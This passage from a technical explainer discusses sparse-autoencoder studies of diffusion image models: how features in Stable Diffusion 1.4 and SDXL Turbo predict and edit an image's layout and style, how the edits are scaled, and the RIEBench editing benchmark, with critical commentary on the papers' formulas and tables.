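which is the same as adding decoder directions to the original. The formula is useful when the aim is to set a feature to a fixed value. Removing the dog feature completely means subtracting 2.8 times its direction, which leaves (0.2, 2.0, 1.0). Subtracting 4 times the direction at every position would give −1.0 for the first number here, and would push the activation even further at positions with no dog.

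An SAE encoder that ends in a ReLU never produces such negative amounts, yet edit directions can have a meaningful reverse, as the negative smile shift showed. Language-model researchers call edit directions steering vectors. In *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, Mayne et al. (2024) found that encoding these vectors with an SAE gives misleading results for two reasons. The vectors can have negative components along feature directions, and they lie outside the range of inputs for which SAEs are designed. An Asyrp shift can also have negative components, and it probably lies outside that range too, since it is a difference between activations. Passing it through an SAE is therefore an unreliable way to find out which features it contains.

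Adding directions is usually better for placing or strengthening something, but removal involves a trade-off. Suppose the third number in the example also carries information about the dog that the SAE missed. Subtracting the dog direction leaves this information in place, and the up path can still use it. Decoding with the dog feature set to zero gives (0, 1.5, 0), which removes this information but also part of the grass.

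How much decoding degrades the image depends on what the SAE learned to reconstruct. If it learned to reconstruct the whole bottleneck activation, everything the up path receives from below passes through the lossy reconstruction. If it learned to reconstruct the attention block's update, the result is $a^{\text{in}} + \hat\Delta + c f_i$, where $a^{\text{in}}$ is the block's original input and $\hat\Delta$ is the reconstructed update, so only the update loses information. Two SAEs with the same explained variance can therefore degrade an image by very different amounts.

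## Stable Diffusion 1.4: features that predict and change the layout of an image

Tinaz and colleagues published a much more detailed study of the bottleneck at NeurIPS 2025. They investigated how early Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the final image's layout during denoising, and whether changing SAE features can alter the layout or the style. Features from the first denoising step already predicted roughly where objects would appear. Editing features early in denoising could place an object in a chosen quarter of the image. Editing them in the middle of denoising changed the style, while objects mostly stayed where they were.

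### Training separate autoencoders

The training data came from 200,000 prompts in LAION-COCO, a large collection of machine-written captions for web images. An earlier workshop version by Tinaz and colleagues gives the number as 1.5 million. The researchers generated images with 50 DDIM steps and a guidance strength of 7.5. They recorded the updates of three attention blocks at $t = 1$, 0.5 and 0: the one at the bottleneck and its nearest neighbours on the down path and the up path. They kept the passes with and without the prompt separate.

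The researchers trained separate SAEs with 5,120 features for each combination of block, time and pass, one with $k = 10$ and one with $k = 20$, which makes 36 SAEs in all. Each SAE is small, with 13.1 million weights in its two matrices. 200,000 images supply 12.8 million bottleneck vectors, enough for 3,125 training updates in batches of 4,096. Training a bottleneck SAE took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

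The explained variance at the bottleneck, in percent, was as follows.

| Time | With prompt, k = 10 | With prompt, k = 20 | Without prompt, k = 10 | Without prompt, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 72.6 |
| t = 0.5 | 50.9 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| t = 0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 50.7 | 57.6 |

Doubling $k$ raises explained variance by six or seven percentage points in every case. Even the best of these SAEs leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, and most leave over 40 percent.

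Tinaz and colleagues were surprised that activations from the pass with the prompt were harder to reconstruct than those from the pass with an empty prompt. At the bottleneck, the gap exists only at $t = 1$. This is probably because the network's input at that time is almost pure noise and an empty prompt adds nothing that differs between images, so the empty-prompt pass has less to encode. By $t = 0.5$, the noisy image contains the scene, and both passes receive it.

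Each SAE learns its own dictionary, so feature 500 at $t = 1$ may be unrelated to feature 500 at $t = 0.5$. *SharedSAE* (2026) groups the study with others that learn an independent dictionary at each fixed position in the network, and contrasts them with later designs that use one dictionary for all of denoising. Separate SAEs can each specialise in one noise level, but the researchers had to match features from different SAEs by their labels to follow a concept through time.

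### Labelling features by where they are active

Many SAE studies ask a language model to summarise what a feature's most activating examples have in common. Tinaz and colleagues decided against this because such a model can imagine objects that aren't there, its answers depend on how the question is worded, and it can take in only a small number of images. Their alternative compares the places where a feature is active with the places where objects are:

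1. Generate images from 40,000 LAION-COCO prompts that played no part in SAE training, and store the activation map of every feature.
2. Run three existing vision models on each finished image. RAM lists the objects in it, Grounding DINO locates each one, and SAM outlines it. This produces a named mask for every object.
3. Rescale each feature's activation map so that it runs from 0 to 1, and keep the positions above 0.1.
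4. Compare this region with each object mask. If the IoU is above 0.5, add the object's name to the feature's list.

Suppose a feature peaks at 4.0 in an image and exceeds 0.4 at 12 of the 64 bottleneck positions. A dog in the finished image covers 15 positions, including 10 of those 12. The IoU is 10/17, or 0.59, so the feature gets the label "dog". If they shared only 8 positions, the IoU would be 8/19, or 0.42, and the feature would not get the label.

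The researchers call the collection of lists a concept dictionary. The list for one feature from the up-path block, for example, includes "field", "pasture", "football field", "lawn" and "golf course". They condense each list into a single vector by averaging the Word2Vec vectors of its words. Word2Vec is an older language-processing method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways.

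This procedure scales to many more images than a language model can summarise. It is also stricter in one respect, because the feature has to be active in the part of the image where the dog is. But it has several weaknesses that matter for the later experiments.

As described, the method adds a word to a feature's list after a single sufficiently good overlap. Over 40,000 images, some overlaps will be accidental. Averaging the word vectors reduces the effect of these errors, but the layout edits use every feature whose list contains the object's name, so one wrong word can bring an unrelated feature into the edit.

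Size also affects the labels. A feature that is active at all 64 positions has an IoU of 0.63 with any object that fills 40 of them, so a feature for painterly style can get labels such as "wall" or "sky". A 40 by 40 pixel object, however, covers only 39 percent of the 64 by 64 pixel patch for one bottleneck position. If the comparison uses full-resolution masks, no bottleneck feature can get a label from that object, even if the feature responds to it well.

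The vocabulary is limited to things a detector can identify and outline. Lighting, pose and texture have no masks, so the pipeline would miss a feature for a dog's pose or label it "dog".

### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used the labels to predict, before the image was finished, where an object would appear. They used the word vectors of the most active features at each position to assign it a single vector, then compared this vector with the Word2Vec vector of a noun from the prompt. The positions where the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold formed the predicted mask for that noun.

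In a simplified example with two-number vectors, "dog" might be (1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1). A position with the vector (0.9, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "dog", while a position with (0.3, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first position belongs to the dog mask.

The test used every noun in 5,000 new prompts, except nouns missing from Word2Vec and nouns whose objects the vision models could not find in the finished image. Because of the second exclusion, the test measures only how well the features predict where objects appear. It cannot show whether they predict that the model will leave out an object named in the prompt.

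Masks predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects' masks in the finished image. For two masks of 20 positions each, this means about eight shared positions. The match is rough, and judging it would require comparing it with chance, since a mask always placed at the centre of the picture would also overlap with many objects. In a more striking example, the predicted masks for the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background" show the general location of each object, while the model's estimate of the clean image at that step contains nothing recognisable. The activations are computed even before that estimate, because the bottleneck is halfway through the network.

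Accuracy was higher at $t = 0.5$ and changed little after that. Tinaz and colleagues attribute part of this plateau to the reference masks, which they think are often less accurate than their own predictions at $t = 0$. A more detailed mask can also get a lower IoU. In one example, the predicted mask for "church" covers the whole building at $t = 0.5$ but leaves out the doors and windows at $t = 0$, presumably because more specific features are active there instead. This lowers the IoU if the reference mask covers the whole building.

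Of the three blocks, the up-path block gave the most accurate masks and the bottleneck the least accurate. The researchers attribute this to resolution, since the bottleneck has an 8 by 8 grid and the other two have 16 by 16 grids. Shrinking the larger maps to 8 by 8 before scoring them would show whether anything else is involved. A better reconstruction score does not guarantee better layout prediction. The bottleneck SAE had the best score despite its less accurate masks, explaining 57.3 percent of the variation at $t = 0$ with the prompt and $k = 20$, compared with 52.5 percent for the up-path block and 44.8 percent for the down-path block.

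### What it means for the layout to be there at the start

Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the composition of the image emerges during the first step. With DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image, so in one sense the composition is fixed even before that step. The experiment shows that some information about the composition is already in a simple, readable form at the bottleneck on the first pass.

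Part of this early layout information probably comes from the noise. *Training-Free Object-Background Compositional T2I via Dynamic Spatial Guidance and Multi-Path Pruning* (Deng et al., 2026) cites recent evidence that the starting noise shapes the coarse structure and overall layout of an image early in denoising. Consistent with this, features in the SAE study from the pass without the prompt also coarsely predicted the layout at the first step, although less accurately. That pass receives only the noise and an empty prompt, so it has no information about which objects the prompt mentions. Either the noise favours some places over others for whatever the prompt requests, or part of the score reflects where objects usually appear in pictures. A control that pairs each prediction with the reference mask from another image would help to separate these explanations.

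*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) had already found scene structure early in denoising, without using SAEs. It used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. In a latent diffusion model, the probes could outline the main object by the second denoising step. Their predictions of depth, the distance of each part of the scene from the viewer, improved sharply over the first five steps and hardly at all afterwards. Standard vision models did much worse on the partly denoised images. One could not find the main object, and another failed to estimate depth until step 11.

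The main discovery, that a diffusion model represents a scene before it is visible, therefore doesn't depend on SAEs. But one SAE supplies features for many nouns, as well as directions for editing, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of each property in advance. Probes would still make a good benchmark for SAEs. If a probe trained on the same bottleneck activations predicted object masks with an IoU well above 0.26, the SAE or its labels would be losing layout information that the activations contain.

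### Local, global and context-free features

Tinaz and colleagues sorted the features into three kinds by looking at their activation maps. Most were local features, active over a region with a single meaning, such as a pavement, a plate, a face or a hat. Several local features often covered the same region. For example, in a picture of food in a bowl, several were active on the food, and the researchers suggest that they describe different aspects of it, such as "food" and "round".

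Global features were active fairly evenly across the picture. The researchers think these features represent artistic style, setting or atmosphere. They found them at all three times and in all three blocks.

Context-free features were active only in fixed places, such as in a corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed. To find them, the researchers looked for features whose activation maps varied least from image to image. The images that activated these features most strongly typically had nothing visible in common.

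Tinaz and colleagues suspect that context-free features are a side effect of training. If an SAE can't find $k$ meaningful features at some position, it can still lower its error by using directions unrelated to the content. In the workshop version, they suggest that the SAE uses them as "registers", which store information that doesn't depend on the scene. The features may also come from the U-Net itself. Positions at the border of a grid have fewer neighbours, so convolutions process them differently from the interior, and corners and edges may have distinctive activations in every image. Features that encode this would describe the network accurately but be of little use for editing images. They might also help explain why reconstruction was best at $t = 1$ without a prompt. When images differ only in their noise, position may account for more of the variation, and it is easy to encode.

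The published study also includes scores for cohesion and separability. In general, cohesion means that the members of a group resemble one another, and separability means that different groups are distinct. A dictionary can have cohesive features without being very separable. For example, "field", "pasture" and "lawn" form a cohesive list, but several features in the dictionary may represent the same stretch of grass. This overlap does little harm when predicting layout, since any of the features would give the right answer, but changing one feature to edit an image may leave others in place that represent the same object.

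### Moving an object to a quadrant

An activation map shows only that a feature and an object occur together. To test whether features affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quadrant, which covers 16 of the 64 bottleneck positions. They looked up the object's name in the concept dictionary and collected every feature whose list contained it. Let $C$ be this set of features and $S$ the positions in the target quadrant. Let $z_{ij,c}$ be the activation of feature $c$ at the position in row $i$ and column $j$. For every feature in $C$, the aim is to change this activation to a chosen strength $\beta$ inside the quadrant and to zero everywhere else.

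To avoid the SAE's reconstruction error, the researchers added decoder directions $f_c$ to the attention block's original update $\Delta_{ij}$:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{if } (i,j)\in S\\[4pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same $\beta$ did not work equally well for different objects, so they multiplied $\beta$ at each position by $\|z_{ij}\|$, the length of the feature activation vector there.

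The paper describes this edit as equivalent to setting the activations to $\beta$ and zero, but the edit ignores how active each feature already is. The correct version is

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \sum_{c\in C} (\beta - z_{ij,c})\,f_c & \text{if } (i,j)\in S\\[4pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} z_{ij,c}\,f_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The difference is negligible inside the quadrant when $\beta$ is large, but outside it the printed formula subtracts one unit of every direction regardless of what is there.

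| Feature's activation outside the quadrant | Change that would set it to zero | Change in the printed formula | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 3 |

Where the dog is strongly present, most of it remains. Where there is no dog, the edit pushes the activation in a direction the SAE's encoder would never produce, since its feature activations can't be negative. The quadrant test is therefore mainly a test of adding an object, and is weaker evidence that removing features removes an object from the rest of the picture.

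The researchers ran the test in three stages of denoising, each with its own SAE, trained at $t = 1$, 0.5 or 0. Placing the object in a random quadrant would succeed 25 percent of the time.

| Stage | Range of t | Steps edited, out of 50 | Strength β | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | about 20 | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | about 20 | 400 | 0.35 |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | about 10 | 1,000 | 0.23 |

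In the example pictures, early edits guided objects to the chosen quadrants and preserved things the researchers had not targeted, such as a flower. Edits in the middle stage distorted the image without moving its main objects, but sometimes changed what was already in the quadrant. In one picture, a large book took up most of the scene and a tea cup stood in the top left. An edit for "book" in the top left turned the cup into another book and did not move the large one. The positions of objects therefore seem to be settled by that stage, although the bottleneck can still influence what some of them are. Edits in the final stage changed only small details.

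### Changing the style

For style, Tinaz and colleagues added a single feature's direction at every position:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \beta_{ij} f_c, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \beta\,\frac{\|z_{ij}\|}{\sum_{i,j}\|z_{ij}\|}$$

The fractions sum to 1, so $\beta$ is the total strength for the whole image. If all 64 positions have feature-activation vectors of equal length, a strength of 10 adds 0.16 times the direction at each position.

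The researchers chose three features at $t = 0.5$ by using their labels and looking at the images that activated them most. Feature 1722 corresponded to a cartoon look, feature 524 to beach scenes with sea and sand, and feature 2137 to paintings. For the other two times, they picked the features with the most similar Word2Vec vectors.

| Stage | Strength β | Success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 69% | 0.653 |
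| Middle | 10 | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 10 | 78% | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates, so the figures here follow its table. The rates appear to count every image whose CLIP similarity to the intended style rose by any amount. If so, an edit that changed images at random would succeed about half the time, and a slight but consistent change could have a high success rate. This would explain how edits in the final stage reached 78 percent even though the researchers describe their effect as minor changes in texture.

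The other measures separate the stages more clearly. In the middle stage, the average CLIP similarity rose from 0.199 to 0.220. Early edits raised it by only 0.007 and changed the images far more (LPIPS 0.653). Visually, early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, middle edits gave it a cartoon look or a sandy texture and kept the objects in place, and final edits had little effect. Success rates also varied between features. In the middle stage, the beach feature succeeded in 96 percent of images and the painting feature in 88 percent, while the weakest early feature succeeded in 58 percent.

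In the workshop version, Tinaz and colleagues had chosen different features for the early stage, including one for comic-book covers and posters, one for computer screens and one for books. Edits with the same feature gave different images similar patterns of lines, edge directions and gradients, but no recognisable artistic style. They suggested that early features represent low-level visual properties, and that the one labelled "books" may stand for book-like shapes. In the published version, they say instead that the early stage shapes composition and that abstract concepts such as style emerge later. Both accounts fit the pictures, because a layout consists partly of large edges and gradients. A feature for a certain arrangement of lines could therefore change the composition without representing any object.

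The matching of features between stages is a weak point. Features are labelled with names of objects, and the early counterpart of a painting feature is the one with the most similar list of objects, which may not represent painting at all. Early style edits could therefore have failed because the bottleneck doesn't represent style at that stage, or because the researchers edited the wrong features. Applying the direction from $t = 0.5$ during the early stage would be a simple additional test. The cartoon feature is a more convincing match, because it is number 1722 in all three SAEs. SAEs that started from different random weights would be unlikely to have the same feature at the same number out of 5,120, so these three probably shared a starting point and some features stayed aligned. Feature 1722 isn't the only one for its style, since the workshop version used feature 1314 at $t = 0.5$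 to produce a cartoon look.

### Timing and strength

Tinaz and colleagues interpret these results as an effect of timing, with layout open to change in the early stage and style in the middle stage. But the quadrant test doesn't isolate timing, because the strength of the edits also differed between stages. Early edits were ten times as strong as middle edits and four times as strong as final ones. The final stage also had half as many steps as each of the others. Multiplying strength by steps gives 80,000 for the early stage, 8,000 for the middle and 10,000 for the final stage. From these totals alone, one might expect the early edits to work best.

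The sampler also gives a change in the predicted noise more effect early on. If an edit shifts the predicted noise by the same amount $\delta$ throughout a stage, its total effect on the image is proportional to the change in $r = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ over that stage, as in the earlier calculation for Asyrp. With the standard noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.x, $r$ falls from about 14 at the start to 2.3 at $t = 0.6$, 0.57 at $t = 0.2$ and nearly zero at the end. The same $\delta$ has about seven times as much effect in the early stage as in the middle one, and more than twenty times as much as in the final one. This timing effect applies to any edit and doesn't show that the bottleneck has stopped representing layout.

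Other details favour the researchers' interpretation. The middle edits already distorted the images at a strength of 400, so a tenfold increase might well have ruined them without moving anything. The extra strength may also matter less than it appears to, because residual blocks in the U-Net normalise their inputs. Once an edit dominates an activation, making it larger barely changes the normalised values. A mismatch between the SAE and the noise level cannot explain the early success either. The early edits applied the SAE from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.6$, a longer stretch than in either of the other stages, and Tinaz and colleagues found that it still worked at these nearby times.

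The style results are better controlled, since the strengths were similar across stages (8, 10 and 10). The researchers also varied the strength of the cartoon edit within each stage. No strength produced a consistent cartoon look in the early stage. Higher strengths intensified the look in the middle stage, and even strong edits changed only texture in the final stage. A similar sweep for the quadrant test, measuring success and image quality at several strengths in each stage, would show how much of the drop from 0.80 to 0.35 comes from timing.

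Work without SAEs supports the general order of events, in which the coarse content of an image settles before its details. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that add noise to a finished image up to some time $t$ and then denoise it again. With a small amount of noise, the class of the image stays the same and only low-level features change, such as the eyes of a leopard. With more noise, there is a sharp transition at which the class can change. These experiments don't test whether style has a period of its own between the two.

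*CAST* (2026) compared the running estimate of the clean image with the prompt at every denoising step in three newer text-to-image models. CLIP similarity rose steeply during roughly the first 10 to 20 percent of denoising and then levelled off. The curve bent after 11 percent for SD3.5-Large, 14 percent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent for FLUX.2-dev, and by then the estimates already showed the main layout. Tinaz and colleagues had predicted that other models would behave much like Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they thought the denoising objective matters more than the architecture. The *CAST* measurements agree with this prediction about layout, but they were made on the models' outputs and do not show whether SAE features in those models would permit the same edits.

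### Why the layout edits needed such large strengths

A strength of 4,000 is extraordinary if we take the formula literally. The edit multiplies it by $\|z_{ij}\|$, which is at least as large as the largest feature activation at that position. Each selected direction therefore enters the quadrant with a coefficient at least 4,000 times as large as any previous feature activation at that position. If $\|z_{ij}\|$ is 5, the coefficient is 20,000, whereas a style edit of strength 10 adds about 0.16 at each position. Such a large difference within the same layer is hard to believe, and the code may scale the layout edits differently from the printed formula. Even if both kinds of edit used the same scaling, the early layout edits would still be 500 times as strong as the early style edits.

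Tinaz and colleagues blame the leakage of unedited information through the skip connections and the pass without the prompt.

The part about guidance doesn't fit the guidance formula in the workshop version by Tinaz and colleagues. Under that formula, editing only the pass with the prompt makes an edit 8.5 times as strong within that step as editing both passes. This agrees with Surkov and colleagues, whose edits worked best when they pushed the two passes in opposite directions. If both passes receive the edit, there is also no unedited pass for information to leak through.

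Skip connections are a more plausible cause. The swapping experiment by Schaerf and colleagues suggests that a bottleneck edit meant to move a dog would have to compete with the layout information these connections carry.

Leakage can't be the whole explanation, however, because the early style edits passed through the same network and drastically changed the composition at a strength of 8. A modest change at the bottleneck is evidently enough to disturb the layout, but imposing a particular layout seems to require much more strength when the starting noise and the skip connections tend to produce a different one.

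The choice of features may contribute too. The layout edits add together every direction whose list contains a given word, even if the word is there because of an accidental overlap. Some of these directions may have no effect on the object or work against it. Repeating the test with one carefully chosen feature, and with random directions of the same length, would show how much of the strength the method wastes on such directions.

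Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers, which have no U-Net, to avoid the leakage. The bottleneck may also not be the best place to control layout. In *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues hypothesise that a block on SDXL Turbo's down path determines what the image shows, while the bottleneck adds only "low-level abstract semantics".

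## SDXL Turbo and Revelio: how the bottleneck differs from other layers

The hypothesis about SDXL Turbo comes from Surkov and colleagues' comparison of SAEs trained on the bottleneck and three other blocks. They found the bottleneck features the hardest to interpret and the least effective for editing. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several other models. In its examples, bottleneck features group images by the object's position, while later layers separate breeds and textures. Neither result fits easily with the strong layout edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

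### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the 1.x models. Distillation here means further training that lets the network generate an image in one to four steps, instead of the 20 or more that the original (base) model needs. By default, SDXL Turbo doesn't use classifier-free guidance, so each step is a single pass through the U-Net.

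The prompt enters this U-Net through eleven transformer blocks. To find the influential ones, Surkov and colleagues removed one block's update at a time and looked at the images generated from five prompts. Removing down.2.1, the last block on the down path, changed the whole composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. The block up.0.1 seemed to add most of the colours and textures, and up.0.0 local details. Removing mid.0, the transformer block in the bottleneck, had a subtle effect that they found hard to describe. They trained SAEs on these four blocks.

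The training data came from one-step generation with 1.5 million LAION-COCO prompts. Each block produced a 16 by 16 grid of updates per image. This gave 384 million vectors per block, 30 times as many as each bottleneck SAE for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on. All four blocks have the same grid size, so the bottleneck of SDXL Turbo is no coarser than the other three blocks.

The researchers tested reconstruction by replacing a block's update with the SAE's version of it and generating the image again. The table gives the results for 5,120 features and $k = 10$. Pixel change is the sum of the differences in the three colour channels, with a maximum of 765.

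| Block | Explained variance | Mean pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 65.0 | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 44.0 | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 42.1 | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 39.8 | 0.145 |

The bottleneck had the lowest explained variance of the four blocks, both here and in the five other combinations of $k$ and dictionary size that the paper lists. But losing 41 percent of the variation in mid.0 changed the image less than losing 26 percent in down.2.1, which again suggests that the rest of the network depends less on what mid.0 adds.

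The SAE itself probably did not cause the weak edits. An SAE with the same $k$ and dictionary size explained a similar share of the variance (56.4 percent) in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 bottleneck at $t = 1$, and the layout edits there worked.

### From one step to many

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of three denoising times. Surkov and colleagues applied their SAEs, trained on one-step generation, to SDXL Turbo with four steps and to the SDXL base model with 20, without retraining. Explained variance stayed high throughout denoising in both models. Feature activations settled quickly, then changed little from one step to the next.

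Activations can drift slowly even when neighbouring steps are similar. Two vectors 18 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95, but five such turns in the same direction add up to a right angle, where the similarity is zero. Comparing the first and last steps would be a stricter test. The explained variance is better evidence because it shows that the dictionary still fits late activations, even if different features have become active.

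Edits in the base model also worked. In runs of 25 steps, the researchers added features for a tiger texture, a cartoon look, a beard and other visible properties. Editing at every step changed the image heavily, and starting later preserved more of the original. When they restricted the edit to five steps at a time, features from up.0.1 began to work at later steps than features from down.2.1.

This order resembles the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where edits early in denoising affected layout and edits in the middle affected style. One-step generation has no early and middle steps, and Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo instead progresses from composition to material and style across its layers. If they are right, a layer's role in a one-step model may partly correspond to a period of denoising in a multi-step one.

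The transfer also occurs outside U-Nets. An SAE trained with one-step generation on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer with no bottleneck, learned features that also worked in four-step FLUX Schnell and in the related FLUX-dev model with 25 steps. None of these SDXL or FLUX examples tests whether a feature can move an object to a chosen place.

### What the bottleneck features respond to

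Surkov and colleagues examined the most active features in each block for a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Features in down.2.1 corresponded to parts of the scene, such as the sloth, the suit and the strings of lights. Features in up.0.0 corresponded to small parts, such as collars, suit buttons and an animal's lower jaw, and those in up.0.1 corresponded to lighting, shadow and hair texture.

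The nine features from mid.0 were different. Many seem to describe where a position lies within an object or the picture, and some apply to many kinds of object. One was active on the lower right part of faces, another on the left part of animal faces, and a third along the left border of the main object. Others were active on chests, on necks, at the edge of the picture, or on people in the background. The researchers couldn't interpret one of the nine. In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues label another mid.0 feature "inside".

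The bottleneck of SDXL Turbo has features for positions, but also many for ordinary things. The paper lists example captions for the first six and last six features in each dictionary, which amount to a random sample because training started from random weights. For about half of the twelve mid.0 features, the captions share an obvious subject, such as ceiling fans, kitchens, car dashboards, painted nails or people holding signs. The examples for another feature are a guitar pedal, an engagement ring and a pink sneaker. This feature could represent a position within an object or nothing coherent, and we can't tell which from captions of whole images.

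The bottleneck and the other three blocks all encode position. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit grid coordinates, but linear probes could predict the row and column from the input to each block. Their accuracy was 98.5 percent for mid.0 and between 95.6 and 99.4 percent for the other three. This makes it more plausible that the context-free features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 come from the U-Net itself and not from SAE training.

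To measure how specific each feature was, Surkov and colleagues took the images that activated it, kept the 5 percent with the strongest activations, and picked ten of those at random. They then averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs of the ten images. A high score means that the images resemble one another. They did the same for individual neurons inside the blocks.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons | Difference |
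|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Random images scored 0.57 and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. The mid.0 features scored 41 percent of the way from the first value to the second, compared with 31 percent for mid.0 neurons and 59 percent for down.2.1 features. The features' advantage over neurons at the bottleneck is probably real, since the margin of error is about 0.006 for the SAE score and would be about 0.014 for the neuron score even with a sample of only 100 neurons. But the advantage is small, and an SAE adds much less at the bottleneck than in down.2.1.

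The measure also puts the bottleneck at a disadvantage because CLIP compares the content of whole pictures. A feature that reliably detects the left border of the main object could still score close to 0.57, because its top images might show a bottle, a horse and a church. A fairer test for such a feature would outline the main object in each image and check whether the feature is active along its left side.

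Other tests in the paper cover only down.2.1, not the bottleneck. They rely on feature descriptions written by GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and the researchers found these satisfactory only for down.2.1. In that block, a feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of the images generated from prompts close to its description, against 6 percent for a random baseline. The tests of whether a feature alone can generate matching content also cover only down.2.1.

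### How much an edit at the bottleneck changes the image

Surkov and colleagues measured the effect of features by scaling them where they were already active. For a feature with activation $z_{ij}$ and decoder direction $f$, the edited update is

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \beta\,z_{ij}\,f$$

The original update contains roughly $z_{ij}f$, so the edited one contains roughly $(1+\beta)z_{ij}f$. Setting $\beta = -1$ would remove the feature. The experiment used $\beta$ values of −10, −5, 5 and 10. Its negative edits therefore go far beyond removal, since even −5 leaves the feature at −4 times its original activation.

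The researchers then compared how much pixels changed inside and outside the area where the feature was active. According to the caption of their table, the first number in each pair is the change outside this area and the second is the change inside. The first number is larger in all 16 pairs, but they describe edits in up.0.0 and up.0.1 as stronger inside in the text, so the caption and the text can't both be right.

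The caption probably has the order reversed. The formula adds nothing where $z_{ij}$ is zero, so any change outside the active area has to spread there through later layers. In the example pictures, edits in up.0.1 also stay mostly where the researchers painted them. The table below follows the order in the text, with the change inside the active area first.

| Strength β | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
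|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 125.0 / 26.8 |
| −5 | 124.2 / 94.4 | 39.4 / 18.5 | 77.7 / 23.7 | 73.1 / 16.4 |
| 5 | 101.4 / 78.7 | 33.2 / 15.2 | 63.6 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| 10 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

On this reading, edits at the bottleneck are fairly local, changing the image about twice as much inside the active area as outside it. They also have the weakest effect at every edit strength, producing roughly half to two thirds as much change inside the area as edits at the next weakest block. At $\beta = 5$ the change inside is 33.2, or about 11 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel. Replacing the whole mid.0 update with its SAE reconstruction changed images by 44.0 on average, so boosting one feature fivefold had less effect than the SAE's reconstruction error. In the other three blocks, the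 boost had more effect than the error.

Moving an object changes many pixels, so the small numbers make it unlikely that these edits changed the layout much. But the numbers cover only features that were already active, edited at these strengths. They don't show the effect of adding a bottleneck feature where it was absent, as in the quadrant test.

### RIEBench

For a test closer to practical editing, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that moves features from one image to another during generation. It works as follows:

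1. Take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute bunny with big eyes and a cute pig with big eyes, and generate an image from each with the same starting noise.
2. Outline the pig and the bunny with Grounded SAM2, a model that finds objects from a text description.
3. Rank the SAE features by how much more prominent they are in the pig than in the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny image again, adding the top-ranked features inside the outline and, for most kinds of edit, subtracting the lowest-ranked ones.

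The ranking score for feature $c$ is

$$\gamma_c = \frac{s^{\text{pig}}_c}{\sum_{c'} s^{\text{pig}}_{c'}} - \frac{s^{\text{bunny}}_c}{\sum_{c'} s^{\text{bunny}}_{c'}}$$

where $s_c$ is the feature's average activation within the outline over all denoising steps, and the sums cover all features in the same block. Suppose a snout feature averages 3 in the pig, where the activations of all features add up to 30, and 0.2 in the bunny, where they add up to 20. Its score is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. A feature for big eyes that averages 3 out of 30 in the pig and 2 out of 20 in the bunny scores zero, so the edit leaves it alone.

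The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. They cover nine kinds of edit, including adding an object and changing a pose, a colour or the style. The researchers checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and discarded those where the images or outlines were wrong, which left 296. Later researchers reused the prompts to test the timing of edits.

RIEBench scores each edit by its CLIP similarity to the new prompt and its LPIPS distance from the original image. It compares SAE features with two alternatives. One transfers individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other, called steering, transfers the block's whole update.

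In an earlier version of their paper, Surkov and colleagues reported that SAE features gave finer-grained transfer than neurons or steering. In the October 2025 version, they report no significant difference for most kinds of edit. Neurons did better at replacing objects when the edit was allowed to change the image a lot. SAE features and steering both did better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. No method worked well for poses, and deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

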